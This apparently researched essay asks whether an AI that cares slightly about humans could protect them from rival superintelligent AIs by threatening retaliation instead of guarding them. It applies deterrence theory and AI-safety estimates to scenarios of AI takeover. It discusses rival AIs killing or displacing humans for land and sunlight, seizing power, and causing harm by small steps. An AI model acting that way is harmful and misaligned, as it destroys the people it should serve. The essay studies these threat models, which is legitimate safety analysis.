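# Could an AI protect humans by threatening retaliation instead of defending them?

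## How an AI could protect humans from other AIs

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Strategists developed most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s for nuclear-armed states, but it applies to any parties that can hurt one another and foresee the consequences. Powerful AI systems may one day be such parties. If humans share the world with several AI systems much stronger than themselves, they may be unable to stop an attack on their own, and would then depend on whichever system had a reason to protect them.

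Suppose there are five such systems of about equal strength. Four are indifferent to humans. The fifth, the protector, cares about them somewhat and would give up, say, a thousandth of its resources to see them live well. One of the other four, the rival, wants the land where humans live and grow food, and the sunlight that falls on it, for its own power plants and computers. Humans are in its way, and it could clear them off the land in a few days if nobody interfered.

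The case assumes that at least one system cares about humans, which some researchers think very unlikely. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal on humanity's behalf. But they think developers are nowhere near able to do that. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more hopeful. It estimates a roughly 85% chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and perhaps a 30% chance that the motive would be above one part in a thousand, which is about the strength of the protector's. Even if a system does care, it still has to decide how to use its resources to protect humans.

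### Upkeep, defence and the threat of retaliation

Upkeep means the time and resources needed to keep humans alive and well when nobody attacks them. Most of it is probably delay. AI systems that expanded their industry as fast as they could would wreck the human habitat, perhaps by boiling the oceans, so sparing humans means expanding a little more slowly. Delay matters to an AI with very large ambitions because distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Redwood Research estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that upkeep would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually command. Leaving the Earth intact would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might take around a trillionth.

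These are rough guesses, but they leave a wide margin for error. If upkeep takes one billionth of all resources, a protector that controlled a fifth of all resources and would give up a thousandth of its share could provide 200,000 times what is needed. Even if upkeep took a thousand times more than estimated, the protector could still provide 200 times the required amount.

However, the estimate can fail when AIs compete. Redwood Research makes an exception for several AIs in an industrial race that they cannot coordinate to slow down. Keeping humans alive might then take a substantial part of any one AI's resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Going a few days faster hardly increases the total that AIs can obtain, but it can get one AI a much larger share and leave less for the others. Keeping humans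 alive therefore takes very little of a protector's resources when it is at peace with other AIs, but may take much more when it is racing them.

Defence means forces and barriers that make an attack on humans fail. How much defence the protector needs depends on the forces the rival can bring, and hardly at all on humans' modest needs. A poor village needs as strong a wall as a rich one if the same army is coming. The rival might bring a large force even if it is unwilling to give up more than the land is worth to it. It probably has large forces already, built up with the other four systems in mind, and it might give up almost nothing by turning some of them on humans for a few days. Suppose it can spare a hundredth of its resources for this, and the protector must field half as much to stop it. Defence then takes five thousandths of the protector's resources, which is five times what the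 protector was willing to give and a million times what the humans' upkeep requires.

Other ratios would give other answers, and some people expect defence to need few resources. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that several superintelligent AI police for each human would use little compared with the humans' own metabolic needs, because they would just be more copies of the impregnable machinery found everywhere else in AI society. This argument is sound if defence has already overtaken attack, so that such machinery really is impregnable. That may not be true among five equals that are still arming against one another.

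The protector could also threaten to retaliate against the rival if humans come to harm. This doesn't require physical defenses around the humans. The protector may already have suitable weapons for its own safety, in which case the threat takes few extra resources as long as the rival heeds it. If the rival attacks anyway, the protector must either fight an AI of similar strength or reveal that it was bluffing. Whether it defends humans or threatens retaliation, it must also keep supplying them with food and other upkeep.

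### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the standard terms for the choice between defence and retaliation in a 1959 monograph and his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail, or at least that it cannot succeed without unacceptable losses. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm afterwards. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, still treats this as perhaps the most significant distinction in the academic literature on nuclear deterrence. In the case of the five AIs, a shield that would destroy the rival's machines before they reached the farmland is deterrence by denial, while a threat to wreck the rival's computing centres on another continent once the farmland has gone is deterrence by punishment.

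Snyder also separated deterrence from defence. Colonel Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes him as saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. An AI that defends humans does both, since it may persuade a rival not to attack and still obstructs the rival if it attacks anyway. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a paper on denial strategies, credits Snyder with this point and adds that a defender can show off its denial forces in exercises, whereas willingness to punish is harder to demonstrate. A purely punitive threat works only on intentions, so if it fails, the rival may suffer badly but the humans still die.

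Punishment compensates by threatening greater harm. In a comparison Yamashita draws from Snyder's monograph, an attacker facing denial can be fairly sure of meeting resistance, but it expects limited damage that is fairly easy to estimate. An attacker facing punishment expects far greater damage if the punishment comes, but thinks it less likely to come, because the punisher may hesitate to start an exchange in which it would also be hit. Snyder had nuclear weapons in mind, and the contrast may be milder with other means of punishment. He also allowed that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp. A shield that destroys half of the attacking machines also punishes the rival to some extent, even if the other half get through.

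Both forms of deterrence depend on what the rival believes. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described deterrence as influencing another party's choices "by influencing his expectations of how we will behave". The protector's real intentions therefore matter only so far as the rival can read them. A threat will protect humans if the rival believes it, even if it is a bluff, but not if the rival dismisses it. The rival must also have something to gain from restraint. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction carries an implicit promise to hold back if the other side complies, and that deterrence does not apply where interests are completely opposed. If the protector meant to destroy the rival anyway, threatening to destroy it for harming humans would give it no reason to spare them.

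Strategists also distinguish threats by whom they protect. Direct deterrence is a threat to strike back at anyone who attacks oneself. Extended deterrence is a threat made to protect a third party, as when the United States undertook to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought direct threats were much easier to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, he observed that nobody imagined Churchill checking his calculations before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. Declaring war on Germany over the attack on Poland, however, was a matter of policy, which a government can reconsider. The protector's threat is extended deterrence. The rival would hardly doubt that the protector would fight for its own survival, but it might well doubt that the protector would fight a peer to protect humans.

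### When a threat is enough

How strong must the threat be? Suppose the protector has no shield, so that an attack on humans would certainly succeed. The rival compares two courses. If it leaves humans alone, it gains and loses nothing. If it attacks, it gains an amount G for certain, and with probability p it suffers a loss L. On average an attack is worth G − pL to it, so the threat deters the rival when

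p × L > G.

G is the rival's gain from harming humans, which is the value it puts on the land and sunlight minus whatever it would give up to take them. L is its loss if the protector punishes it. The probability p is how likely the rival thinks punishment is, which depends above all on whether it believes the protector would carry out the threat. If L is twenty times G, the rival holds back as long as it thinks punishment is more than 5% likely. If L is only twice G, that threshold rises to 50%. If L is smaller than G, even certain punishment does not deter it. All three quantities are the rival's own valuations and beliefs, so wrecking computing centres it had already written off would add nothing to L. With four indifferent systems in the world, the condition must hold for each of them, including the one with the most to gain or the least to lose.

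According to a better-known formula, which Yamashita attributes to the political scientist Alexander George, deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where C and R are the attacker's costs and expected damage, and B is its benefit. The factor of (1 − p) implies that the attacker benefits only if nobody responds. That fits an invasion that a response might reverse, but not the present case, because punishing the rival does not bring the humans back, and the rival may well keep the land. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, George's formula requires p to exceed one third, while the condition above requires it to exceed one half.

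Defence reduces the threat that the protector needs by lowering q, the chance that an attack succeeds. The rival compares pL with qG, so a shield that stops half of all attacks halves the threat required. The value of p depends on whether the protector can identify the attacker, as well as on its willingness to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a defender that cannot always tell which of several possible attackers struck, a common difficulty with cyberattacks. If the rival sees an 80% chance that the protector would trace the attack to it, and a 50% chance that the protector would then retaliate, p is 40%. In the paper's model, the defender may also punish an innocent party by mistake. A rival that risks punishment even when it doesn't attack has less to lose by attacking, so strictly speaking p should count only the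 extra risk of punishment that an attack brings.

The condition assumes that the rival calmly weighs its average gains and losses. Schelling defended that assumption as productive for building theory, but warned that the results might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. Later sections examine p, L and G in turn.

Much of the disagreement about whether a threat could protect humans concerns two questions. The first is whether the protector would retaliate once it had nothing to gain. The threat is meant to save humans by preventing an attack, but after an attack, retaliating means a damaging fight with an equally powerful AI on behalf of people who are already dead. A rival that thinks this through may put p, the probability of retaliation, close to zero, whatever the protector has announced.

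An AI that protects humans by threatening retaliation might not need to expand its forces as its rivals grow. American strategists debated a similar question during the Cold War. An introduction printed with the Air & Space Forces Association's version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an essay by Albert Wohlstetter, describes a then popular theory of "minimum deterrence". According to this theory, if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little whether the Soviets could reply with 5,000. The introduction calls the idea a facile way of keeping defence spending down. If the theory holds among AI systems, the protector could keep its forces the same size while its rivals multiplied theirs. But if a stronger rival could destroy the protector's weapons first, or withstand retaliation without much loss, the protector would have to keep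 pace with its rivals, as it would for defence.

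## The view that a threat of retaliation would be enough, and cheap

Nobody seems to have argued at length that an AI could protect humans just by threatening other AIs. Work on AI and deterrence usually concerns other parties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes states deterring one another from pursuing destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a theoretical model, first assumes that humans can impose credible sanctions on a misaligned superintelligence, then weakens their position step by step. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that once AI no longer depends on humans, their only remaining leverage is the ability to impose costs on it. Humans among the five AIs could impose few costs themselves, so the protector would have to do it for them.

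Some writers expect AIs to restrain one another. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), the science-fiction writer David Brin recommends giving AIs incentives to hold each other accountable, even after companies and governments lose control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists coalitions of AIs among the institutions that might stop AIs from harming people. The closest to a full defence is *defect or cooperate*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, which argues that even an AI with no interest in human survival will cooperate with other AIs if they would probably destroy it for refusing. However, that threat mainly protects the AIs from each other.

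The strongest case for the proposal combines arguments made for other purposes. Redwood Research and Paul Christiano both estimated how little an AI gains by harming humans while asking how many people would die after an AI takeover. The calculation of when punishment works resembles one in *defect or cooperate*. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that guarding things takes a lot of resources, and Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about humans. None of these sources concludes that a protector could rely on threats.

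### How little a rival gains

Christiano's estimate comes from his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he guessed that killing humans would get an AI between one billionth and one trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from not having to slow down for them. He thought keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, though he said this depends a lot on how quickly AI industry takes off. Soares had pointed out that an AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel. Christiano accepted that this would speed it up slightly, but called the effect a rounding error compared with the delay.

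Ryan Greenblatt uses the same reasoning in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research to reach the estimate given earlier, of well under a billionth. Neither estimate comes with a detailed calculation, but the rough size is easy to check. The resources within reach shrink over billions of years as galaxies recede, so a year's delay loses roughly one part in several billion, and a month's delay loses a twelfth of that. The agreement between the two estimates is only weak evidence, because both are based on the same reasoning.

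The share of sunlight an AI would lose by sparing the Earth is about as small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky says the Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He argues that Arnault would refuse, and that an AI that doesn't care about humans would refuse too, however little the sunlight is worth to it. The case for deterrence includes this premise, and relies on the protector's threat to give the rival a reason to leave the gap that the small loss alone does not provide.

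G, the rival's gain from harming humans, might include more than land and light. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would rather remove them than guard against that. Christiano thinks this matters little to a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep humans' chance of seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. But for a weak AI, killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict. The rival would at least have no reason to exploit humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* contrasts them with factory-farmed animals, which suffer because farmers extract value from them. Technologically mature AIs would have no such use for people.

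These estimates describe AIs that already hold power. Redwood Research assumes that AIs have seized effectively all of it and then asks what they would do with humans, so nobody is left who could take a share from them while they wait a month. The estimates are also fractions of everything that AIs would eventually own. If the rival controls a fifth of that total and could keep the whole gain, a gain of one billionth of the total is five billionths of the rival's own share.

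### How small the punishment can be

A threat deters the rival when the rival's expected loss, p × L, is greater than its gain, G. Suppose G is one billionth of the rival's resources, and the protector threatens to destroy one millionth of them. If the rival sees only a 1% chance that the protector will do it, its expected loss is one hundred-millionth of its resources, which is ten times its gain. If G is five billionths, the expected loss is still twice the gain.

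A threat of very little destruction would be enough. If the rival ran a million identical power plants, the protector could threaten to destroy just one, and the threat would work even if the rival were 99% sure it was a bluff. On the same terms, Arnault might not send $77 to a stranger, but he would do well to pay $77 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $170,000, since that risk costs him $1,700 on average.

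Deterring an AI from seizing the whole world is much harder. *defect or cooperate* describes ten AIs of roughly equal power, one of which wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. It can cooperate and expect a tenth of everything, or it can try to grab everything and end up with nothing if the others stop it. If the others have a 99% chance of stopping it, grabbing is worth 1% of everything on average, while cooperating is worth 9.9%. At 90% the two are nearly equal, with grabbing slightly ahead, and at 50% grabbing is far better. The others deter it only if their chance of stopping it is above about 91%. By contrast, if an AI had to risk everything it owned to gain one billionth more, a chance of punishment slightly above one in a billion would be enough to deter it.

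The same post includes a case closer to the protector's. The paperclip maker is among AIs friendly to humans, which offer to spare it if it accepts a new restriction against harming people. It may well agree, because it can still make paperclips everywhere else. But the friendly AIs outnumber it there, while the protector is one among five. A reader of the post replied that the idea needs a clearer account of how anyone would kill an AI. This is less of a problem for the protector, because it needs to damage only some of the rival's property, which is easier than destroying every copy of a program that can replicate itself.

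Some authors doubt that threats would work on an AI at all. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives on which deterrence depends, and that sanctions and even military force may lose their effect once it can replicate and secure its own computers and energy. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) considers threatening a superintelligence with destruction and finds deterrence insufficient by itself, partly because an AI might not understand the consequences of attacking humans. That worry seems weak for an AI capable of running an industrial civilisation. The 2025 paper's argument is more serious, but it concerns human governments facing an AI they can no longer coerce. An AI as strong as its rival could still damage the rival's computers and power plants, and a rival that wants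 to preserve itself has something to lose.

A very small expected loss might not deter a rival. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well, and that AIs might not either. A rival could overlook a loss of one hundred-millionth of its resources, just as it could overlook the humans in the way of its building programme. The protector would therefore do better to threaten far more than the minimum, which is easy when G is tiny. If the rival faced a 1% chance of losing one thousandth of its resources, its expected loss would be ten thousand times what it could gain.

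### Why a threat could cost less than a guard

If a threat works, the protector never has to carry it out. Guards and shields use resources every day, even when nobody attacks. If the protector already has weapons for its own safety, the expected resources for a threat are mostly those needed to retaliate, multiplied by the chance that the rival ignores the threat. American leaders hoped for a similar saving when they relied on nuclear threats in the 1950s.

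With the five AIs, the protector would give up at most a thousandth of its resources for humans, and defence took five thousandths. Suppose that retaliation would start a war that used up a tenth of the protector's resources. If the rival ignores the threat one time in a thousand, the protector loses one ten-thousandth of its resources on average, which is within its limit. If the rival ignores it one time in a hundred, the average loss reaches that limit. At one time in twenty, the protector loses as much on average as defence would take, and the humans die when the threat fails.

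The protector may also find it easier to destroy things than to guard them. Thiessen gives the example of an AI that defends someone's home. It can't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the power or fry its processor with a laser. To defend the home properly, it would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the home itself, and possibly all of it. Guarding humanity would mean doing this for the farmland, the water supply and the air as well. A protector that retaliates can choose its target, so it needs to reach only something the rival values, and the rival must then guard everything it owns.

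Thiessen's short argument rests on an example and depends on attack being easier than defence. If machinery becomes nearly impregnable, the protector can guard humans with a few copies of it but will struggle to hurt the rival. Threatening retaliation therefore saves the most resources when attacks are easy. But the rival could then also most easily hit the protector's weapons first, which would affect whether deterrence still takes few resources.

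### How much the protector has to care

According to Redwood Research, an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could be enough to save them from AI industry as it expands. It would probably do little to reduce deaths during a takeover, when killing people might help an AI to win. Preventing those deaths would take an AI for which human survival was a main priority. Threats could matter here because they could make a weak motive enough to prevent those deaths too.

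Suppose the protector and the rival are the same size, and the protector uses up as much in destroying something as the rival loses. If the rival is sure it will be punished, a loss of two billionths of its resources will deter it from taking one billionth. A protector willing to give up only one hundred-millionth of its resources for humans could carry out that punishment five times. The defence described earlier would take 500,000 times its limit. This calculation leaves out the rival's response. If a small punishment leads to a large war, the protector will have used far more than it thinks humans are worth.

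Christiano thinks it quite plausible that an AI would care even this much. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* he notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than this on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, and showing respect to gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs' preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways a mind might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see putting the chance at 50%, but not as low as 10%.

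In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano made the argument specifically about weak agents. Humans are the only known example of highly intelligent minds, and he thinks they would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to respect the wishes of weaker creatures, even though kindness was not a goal of their evolution. He also sees almost no selection pressure against an AI being this slightly kind, since it would lose hardly anything.

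Soares replied in the comments that he finds it moderately likely that an AI will care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he does not count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an optimised imitation of them. He suggests that people who set out to preserve nature might similarly make deep changes to it, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. In the separate exchange he added that most of the very many ways to care about weak agents' preferences would not leave humans alive and well. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes so literally that they ruined themselves.

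Christiano answered that this makes kindness sound stranger than it is. If someone tries to help creatures that can talk, and the creatures object strongly, the normal response is to try something else. A helper can avoid killing them without having a perfect theory of what they want. Soares was partly persuaded and came to think it more plausible that an AI would keep existing people around, though he expected it to warp them in some direction it preferred.

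Christiano's evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one species, but Soares doesn't show that ordinary kindness is rare among possible minds. Soares's objection matters for deterrence because a threat protects only what the protector cares about. If the protector values human brains in storage, or a population of improved humans, it has no reason to punish a rival for clearing people off their farmland.

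Slight concern can also fail because an AI may prefer a living Earth to a dead one, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Such an AI would never use even a billionth of the resources in reach on humans, because that is an enormous amount in absolute terms. Christiano and Redwood Research have in mind an AI that will actually give up a small share of its resources, however much it has. The protector has to be of this kind. The rival does not, because its decision depends only on whether pL is larger than G, and an AI that values every star will consider what it might lose as well as what it might gain.

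### When harming humans brings a large gain

We have assumed so far that G is tiny. G may not be tiny in the industrial race that Redwood Research treats as an exception, because a month's delay could lose the race even if it loses very little of the universe.

Suppose the five AIs are in a simple race in which one eventually wins everything and the other four get nothing. Each has a 20% chance of winning. Winning would give the rival five times what it has now, so each extra percentage point in its chance of winning is worth one twentieth of its present resources. If clearing the farmland raises that chance from 20% to 21%, G is one twentieth, fifty million times larger than before.

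The earlier threat now fails, because a 1% chance of losing a millionth is five million times too small to offset a gain of one twentieth. Even a threat to destroy the rival altogether would fail if the rival thought it only 1% likely to be carried out, because the average loss would be one hundredth. The rival would have to think the chance was more than 5%. The table gives the loss that the protector's threat would have to exceed at two levels of p.

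| Rival's gain (G) | Loss to exceed if p is 1% | Loss to exceed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth of its resources | One ten-millionth | Two billionths |
| One millionth | One ten-thousandth | Two millionths |
| One thousandth | One tenth | One five-hundredth |
| One twentieth | More than it has | One tenth |

Damage also hurts a rival more in a race, since losing power plants makes it fall behind. Damage that lowered its chance of winning by ten percentage points would be as bad for it as losing half its present resources, and would deter it if p were above 10%. So deterrence remains possible in a race, but the protector must threaten serious harm and the rival must believe the threat. The protector would be racing too. If feeding and sheltering humans took a substantial part of its resources, a protector willing to give up only a thousandth of them would fail humans even if nobody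 attacked.

G can be large for other reasons. Redwood Research mentions AIs so impatient that they would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. If the loss were exactly one millionth, the original threat would be a hundred times too weak, although a somewhat larger one would be enough. Christiano says an AI might also dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 20% that small motives would fail because of a race, impatience or irrationality. But that figure is for a world after a takeover, where there may be only one AI or several that cooperate. The proposal assumes several powerful AIs from the start, which probably makes a race more likely. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

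Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That AI would then have no rival strong enough to deter it, so humans would survive only if it happened to care about them.

If the race does continue, the competing AIs have some reason to support the protector. If they all spare humans, they all lose the same month, so none falls behind and nobody's chance of winning changes much. The four rivals might therefore accept a rule against harming humans, and even help punish whoever broke it, which would raise both p and L. But each would still be tempted to break the rule, and they would have to agree on it and monitor one another closely enough to enforce it. AIs that could do this might also be able to agree to slow the race, which would make G small again.

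## The view that humans need real defence

Humans might still need real defences even if the protector AI were certain to retaliate and its rivals knew it. A threat restrains only a rival that expects to be identified and has something to lose, while defences can stop any attacker, including one that misreads or ignores the threat. Nobody seems to have made this case at length for a protective AI, but most of the arguments can be found in research on war, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI.

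### Punishment comes after the loss

A rival that is certain it will be punished may still attack because it expects the punishment to be mild or thinks it would win the resulting war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats disagreement about who would win as a main cause of war. In the model he uses, two sides contest a pot of resources, and the winner of a war takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the pot and both sides think the odds are even, each expects 40% of the original pot from fighting, so both would do better to split it in half. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no split can give both that much.

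Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from. Five AIs might be better at measuring one another, but they would have no earlier wars to learn from either, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

Deterrence between states fails too, but states often survive the failure. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a country would lose a hundredth of its territory if it failed. Over a century the country can expect to lose about 1% of its land, and it might recover some of it, as Kuwait recovered all of its territory after Iraq's invasion in 1990. If humans would lose everything when deterrence failed, their expected yearly loss would be proportionally a hundred times as large, and they would have only a 37% chance of lasting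 the century. For that chance to reach 99%, deterrence would have to fail no more than about once in ten thousand years.

The protecting AI's calculation of its own gains and losses leaves out the risk to humans. A threat that fails one time in a hundred is only just acceptable to the AI, but for humans that failure rate means a 1% chance of extinction every time a rival decides whether to attack.

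A shield reduces the risk because some attacks then fail. If it stops nine attacks in ten, it cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, and humans' chance of lasting a century rises from 37% to about 90%. It should also make attacks rarer, since the rival's average gain falls to a tenth. But this supports adding defence to the threat rather than dropping the threat, because a rival that feared no punishment could keep trying, and the shield would have only a 35% chance of holding through ten attempts.

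Attackers also have a reason to make the loss permanent. The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, argues that a state is more likely to seize something if its adversary would struggle to undo the seizure, because retaliation could then only punish. In his model, an attacker that is sure of retaliation compares its costs with (1 − v) times its gain, where v is the chance that retaliation will reverse the gain. The attacker counts half the gain if v is one half and all of it if v is zero, so deterring it when v is zero takes a correspondingly larger punishment. The protector might reverse the rival's gain by driving it off the farmland, but the people would still be dead.

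Maass therefore advises defenders to fortify important places and lengthen the time an invader needs to consolidate control. This suggests that even a shield the rival can eventually break might save many people. If clearing the land took the rival a month instead of a few days, the protector could intervene while most of the people there were still alive.

### Harm in small steps

The rival could take the land gradually. It could seize one valley this year and another the next, warm the rivers with waste heat, or shade a few more fields with its solar collectors. Schelling, in *Arms and Influence*, compared this method to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and soon his parents are calling him back from the deep end. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, so every commitment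 has a threshold below which it isn't enforced, and often nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. An intruder can start below it and advance by steps too small to provoke a response. If anyone objects, the intruder can call the latest step an accident.

Strategists call this salami tactics, because the attacker takes one thin slice at a time. Maass gives the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine as examples. He also cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by taking it than by threatening its owner. That figure covers large seizures as well as small ones, so it shows only that attackers often prefer to act first and leave the defender to respond. According to Maass, threatening war is a poor way to deter small seizures, because the defender must either accept a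 minor loss or start a destructive war over it.

A precise threshold does not solve the problem by itself. If the protector promises to punish any rival that takes more than 2% of the remaining farmland in a year, a rival can take 1.9% every year. After 36 years, about half the farmland will be gone without the rival ever crossing the threshold.

Some harm builds so gradually that there is no obvious moment to retaliate. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because shutting off the water and electricity works as well and is less likely to provoke violence. A blockade is similar, since nobody dies on the first day and each day is only slightly worse than the last. An AI could harm humans in the same way by gradually buying up fertiliser or diverting rivers to cool its computers.

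There may not even be a single culprit. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no one person or AI system is the cause. Suppose humans can tolerate two degrees of warming, and the protector threatens any AI that causes more than one. If each of the four rivals causes 0.9 degrees, the total is 3.6 degrees, but the threat doesn't apply to any of them.

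Goldstein's argument about limits adds to the difficulty. He describes a game in which two sides at war each choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Like Schelling, Goldstein argues that enemies reach this confidence through focal points, which are limits so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them. A shoreline can be a focal point, and so can the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

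Such limits tend to need some symmetry. Each side has a reason to spare the other's civilians if it has civilians of its own, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return. Goldstein is discussing a war between humans and AIs of roughly human ability, so his argument applies only partly to a threat that one AI makes to another. Two AIs would both have computing centres and could easily recognise a limit on attacking those centres. But the protector's threat concerns breathable air and edible crops, which neither AI needs, so a rival may not see the point where people begin to suffer as an obvious place to stop.

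The protector can reply by setting the limits itself and punishing small violations lightly. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling recommended tying threats to visible acts, including harmless ones that prepare for the harm, and leaving as little as possible to judgement. For example, someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog could threaten a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it. Schelling also recommended dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. A threat to end all foreign aid over a little misused money is hard to believe, but a threat to cut the aid slightly after each misuse is more convincing, and the first few cuts show that others will follow.

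Goldstein mentions a similar proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that states publish price lists for military acts. Goldstein's version would match each human city to a computer cluster that the AIs would lose if they attacked the city. The protector could likewise announce how many power plants it would destroy for each square kilometre of farmland lost and each tenth of a degree of warming. Taking 1.9% a year would no longer escape retaliation if the protector measured the total loss from a fixed date. If it also retaliated against every rival for that rival's share of the warming, all four would lose power plants.

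The threat of a small punishment would be enough to deter a rival that has little to gain. If all the farmland is worth only a billionth of the rival's resources, losing one in a million of its power plants would outweigh whatever it gained by taking the land.

This reply is strong against harms that the protector can foresee and measure, but weaker against new ones, because a more inventive rival could find a way to harm humans that isn't on the list. Schelling suggested that a reputation for sometimes reacting unpredictably would make loopholes less tempting, but an AI that reacted unpredictably to equally powerful rivals might start the war it wanted to avoid. A rival in an industrial race might also accept the listed retaliation and cause the harm anyway, unless each penalty was well above what the harm was worth to it.

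Maass concludes that defenders should rely on denial and varied punishments more than on threats of military retaliation. But he acknowledges the dilemma that attackers tend to use salami tactics on things the defender values only slightly, which it is least willing to fortify. Humans are in that position if their protector will give up only a thousandth of its resources for them.

### When the attacker is unknown

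The protector can punish only a rival it can identify. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. It adds that an attacker could use AI to spread false information about who was responsible.

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, at most one of the possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then gets imperfect evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it, so it may miss a real attack, respond to a false alarm or blame the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender gains by punishing a guilty party, which makes its threat believable, but loses by punishing an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only when it is sure enough that the party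 it would punish is guilty.

Their cases show how easily a defender can misidentify an attacker. In 1998 the United States traced an intrusion into its military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team, which found only a room full of servers. The intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli. Other attackers plant false evidence. American authorities say, for example, that Russian military intelligence routed its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

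North Korea was a good choice because it was already under suspicion. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less after any attack. The others then face less risk, so they also attack more often. Among the five AIs, one especially aggressive rival could draw suspicion away from the other three.

Better detection can make matters worse. In one example from the paper, a defender faces two possible attackers, A and B, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure of an attacker's guilt. Its old sensors miss a third of A's attacks. New sensors detect them all, but the attacks that the old sensors missed look like B's work. The table gives the chance of each kind of evidence after an attack.

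| What the defender sees | A attacked, old sensors | A attacked, new sensors | B attacked, old or new sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Evidence pointing to A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evidence pointing to B | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old sensors, evidence pointing to B always meant that B was guilty, so the defender always retaliated. As a result, B attacked at only half of its opportunities, while A attacked at 80%. With the new sensors, the defender detects every one of A's attacks, but evidence pointing to B is now more likely to come from one of them. The chance that B is guilty falls to 38%, so the defender stops retaliating and B attacks at every opportunity. More of the evidence pointing to A then comes from B's attacks, which lowers the defender's confidence in A's guilt from 76% to 62%. The defender stops retaliating against A as well, and A also attacks at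 every opportunity.

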